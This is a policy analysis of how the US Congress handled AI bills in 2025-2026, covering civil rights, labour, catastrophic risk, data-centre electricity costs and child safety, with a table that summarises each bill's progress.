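Floor time in Congress is a better guide to priorities, because party leaders have little of it. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. The next day St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon, but that the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect residents from data-centre costs. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), by late September a weak measure on electricity costs was the only AI bill Congress might plausibly pass before the election.

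Democrats called Ohio Republican Jon Husted's Senate version of the data-center bill toothless. National Journal's *Dems say Husted's data-center bill is toothless. Will it matter?* (2026) suggested that members of both parties might settle for it anyway to show voters they had done something about AI.

| Concern | Main proposal in Congress | Signs of support | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AI Civil Rights Act | Nearly two dozen cosponsors in December 2025; 26 published statements | Introduced twice; the first version died in committee |
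| Work | Bills on surveillance, automated management and reporting of layoffs | Demands from the AFL-CIO and labour researchers | None has become law |
| Catastrophic risk: testing | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Cosponsors from two states | Sent to committee in September 2025 |
| Catastrophic risk: ban | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Some AI company employees; Food & Water Watch | Introduced in September 2026 |
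| Data-centre costs | House bill and Husted's Senate bill | Interest from both parties | House vote planned for September 2026 |
| Children and sexual deepfakes | Take It Down Act; limits on companion chatbots | Sponsors from both parties | Take It Down Act became law in May 2025; chatbot bill did not |

Child safety also drew more attention from Democrats than the three appeals did. Besides the Take It Down Act, bereaved parents got a Senate hearing on chatbots in September 2025. Two more Democratic senators, Warner and Chris Murphy of Connecticut, backed Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on companion chatbots from the start. A politician can support a rule for children without taking a position on diversity policy or on whether AI might destroy humanity.

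Data centres were the more useful issue in the 2026 campaign, because voters could see them and had to pay for electricity. Annie Andrews used them against her opponent in South Carolina's Senate race, and Mills Rodrigo reports that local initiatives against data centres also succeeded in November. These victories don't show that voters wanted limits on frontier models or hiring software. Employers in a county that rejects a data centre can still screen applicants with a program that runs in another state.

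### Did catastrophe push out civil rights?

The timing is evidence against blaming the safety camp for the AI Civil Rights Act's failure to advance. Markey first introduced the bill when Democrats controlled the Senate, before the moratorium, Mythos and Hugging Face. It still stalled, though the session had only a few months left. Congress also does not appear to have shifted time from discrimination to catastrophic risk, since by late 2026 it had not passed a law on either.

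Sanders's record is better evidence that one concern can displace another. His data-centre bill of March 2026 included conditions concerning workers, civil rights, the environment and human survival, but the summary of his September bill covers only dangerous AI. He hadn't abandoned the other subjects, and a narrower bill may be easier to write and explain. But the Hugging Face break-in gave him a specific danger to describe. Progressives also put superintelligence near the top of the list of subjects they told presidential candidates to talk about.

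Advocates on labour and catastrophic risk have helped each other more than either group has helped the civil rights cause. Weingarten linked loss of control over AI to workers' security, and the Future of Life Institute signed the labour groups' letter. In November Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, *Reason* reported. Weingarten asked for the same ban a few weeks later, so a caucus leader and a national union president will be backing it when Democrats take over the committees in January. Supporters of the AI Civil Rights Act will have to introduce their bill for a third time.
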